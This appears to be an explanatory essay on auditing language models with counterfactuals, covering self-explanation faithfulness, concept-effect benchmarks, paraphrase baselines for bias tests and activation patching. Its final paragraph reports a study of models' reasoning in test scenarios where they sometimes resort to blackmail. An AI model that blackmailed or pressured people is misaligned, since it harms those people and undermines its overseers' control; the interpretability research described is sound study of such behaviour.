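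The check has to be done in a new conversation. When the conversation still included the earlier request, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate in mathematics rose from 13% to 61%, and that of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 0% to 86%. The problems were worded the same, so the models were presumably getting the target from the conversation.

In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' table, the larger model from a family succeeds more often than the smaller one in 12 of 18 comparisons and equally often in one, although their text says that smaller models tend to succeed more often. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, also found that larger models did better. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.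 The share of edits that changed the prediction rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. On film reviews, the share was 4% for the smallest Llama and 89% for the largest, averaged over three kinds of prompt.

Kalyvas and colleagues call this share "faithfulness", but it only measures how often the edits worked. A model that rewrote an entire bad review as a good one would score 100%. So they also measured how much of the text stayed the same, using both edit distance and a comparison of sentence meanings because neither is enough alone. The edits mostly stayed close to the original. But they didn't measure how far the edits went past the boundary, which would require knowing the closest counterfactual among all possible texts.

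One of their prompts had the model list the words behind its prediction and then change only those. With the largest Qwen, this cut the average edit to a film review from 22% of the text to 11%, but the success rate fell from 94% to 83%. That looks like the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found. With the largest Llama, the edits also became smaller but the success rate rose from 82% to 89%, so the trade-off isn't universal. The same prompt usually brought the edits closer to words that people had marked as evidence. That makes an explanation more convincing to a reader, but the model may call a review negative for different reasons than people do.

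*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends self-explanations on the grounds that they help to predict a model's behaviour. It tests these predictions on real dataset rows that differ from the original row in few features. An explanation could pass that test without locating the model's decision boundary, so the two findings are compatible.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Given the trend with size, I expect current models to change their own predictions more often. I'm less sure they would stop overshooting, since Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on their task.

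### The average effect of a concept

An auditor may want to know whether a model responds to gender in general, and not just in one application. She can edit that concept in many texts and average the change in the output:

average effect = (1/N) · Σ [ f(text i with the new value) − f(text i with the old value) ].

Each bracket is the individual effect for one text. Suppose a model gives a restaurant review a 0.2 probability of five stars, and 0.5 after an edit turns the rude waiter into a friendly one. The individual effect of service is 0.3. If the same edit lowers the probability by 0.3 for another review, the average effect across the two reviews is zero, although service affects both predictions. An average near zero therefore doesn't prove that a concept has no effect on a model's predictions.

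*CEBaB* (2022) is a benchmark that tests how well explanation methods estimate the effect of a concept on a model's output. People edited restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise). An explanation method scores well if its estimate is close to the actual change in the model's output between the original review and the edited one. Many popular methods did no better than simple matching, which looks for an existing review with the desired value of one concept and the same values of the others.

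In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write the edits, with a prompt that specified which concept to change and which to hold fixed. When the prompt included a few examples, the average error was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for their best matching method and 0.66 for a randomly chosen review. However, matching was up to a thousand times faster than generating edits with ChatGPT.

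A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), reverses this ranking. It contains synthetic interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and personal statements for job applications. For each text, a structural causal model sets the concepts, and GPT-4o writes the text from them, following a template and a made-up persona. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, let the model's equations update the concepts it affects, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same template and persona. Measured against these reference counterfactuals, generated edits had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. The generated edits also ranked pairs of effects correctly only 49% of the time, about as often as guessing.

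Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the older benchmark because human editors wrote its references and the models are good at imitating human editors. But matching has an advantage on the new benchmark, because the texts it retrieves come from the same generator as the references.

The two benchmarks can also measure different effects. In the job applications, gender affects education and work experience, so a model that uses only the qualifications would still show an effect of gender. To test whether a model relies on gender itself, an auditor would have to keep the qualifications fixed.

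With that caveat, GPT-4o responded less to race, gender and age in the job applications than the generating equations imply. Toker and colleagues think developers may have trained it to respond less. In the nurse interviews, though, it responded to race more than any of the other four models they tested did.

### Did the edit change only the concept?

Treating these differences as effects of a concept assumes that the edit changed nothing else that affects the model's output. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed it in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is poor evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

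A changed answer may still show that the model depends on the edited words, but not that it depends on the gender they indicate. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so an auditor has to repeat each prompt to rule out chance as the cause of the change.

Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. They applied this comparison to an earlier study of medical advice, which had concluded that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for one model and one edit, which added expressive words such as "really". Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect. But the study had only 100 cases, and a paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

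The comparison can detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of another's. On short biographies of professors and nurses, making the person female shifted two Qwen models toward "nurse" by about 0.5 in log-odds. That shift would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%. Few biographies were that close to 50%, so the swap changed the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. An auditor who counted only changed answers could easily have dismissed the bias.

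*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* uses another model to check each rewrite, which can catch a pronoun that was left unchanged. But a new first name may also suggest a different age or social class, and the check doesn't show how the audited model will respond to that.

### Changing the internal state

Editing an input shows that the output depends on certain words, but not how the model gets from those words to its answer. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers can change those numbers directly.

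Suppose a model completes "The currency of the country whose capital is Paris is the" with "euro". When we replace "Paris" with "Tokyo", it answers "yen".

1. Run the Tokyo prompt and save the activations at the word "Tokyo" in one of the middle layers.
2. Run the Paris prompt, and at the same layer replace the activations at "Paris" with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish.

If the answer becomes "yen", the later layers use information at that point to choose the currency. The swap doesn't show whether the activations stand for Tokyo, Japan or the yen. Putting them into a prompt about the country's language would help, because an answer of "Japanese" would suggest they carry more than the currency. If the answer stays "euro", the model may hold the same information elsewhere, just as an applicant's savings can keep her approved when a test restores only her income.

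Other methods edit the activations instead of copying them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) replaces the component for one prompt's intermediate concept with the component for its partner's, and tests whether the answer changes to match. It does this in both directions for 1,200 pairs of prompts. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to change the activations so that a chosen continuation becomes more likely and the original one less likely. This is similar to what the prediction term L_pred does to an input, and it may have the same weakness, because activations that produce the desired answer need not resemble any that occur naturally.

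A swap can also create an unnatural state, since it combines parts of two runs that might never occur together. Gat and colleagues warn that interventions on inputs or internal states tend to produce implausible inputs or states unless researchers control them carefully. The model's output after a swap is still evidence of how the later layers respond to the combined state, but it is weaker evidence of what the model does with ordinary text. An internal edit can also change more than its target. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a finding that edits meant to change a character's gender can change the character's profession as well.

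Unnatural changes can also hide a dependence. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models in test scenarios where they might resort to blackmail. Inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences taken from another context, hardly affected how often the models blackmailed. Sentences the model generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The models often ignored the handwritten and borrowed sentences or soon overrode them, so a test that used only those would have suggested that this reasoning hardly mattered.
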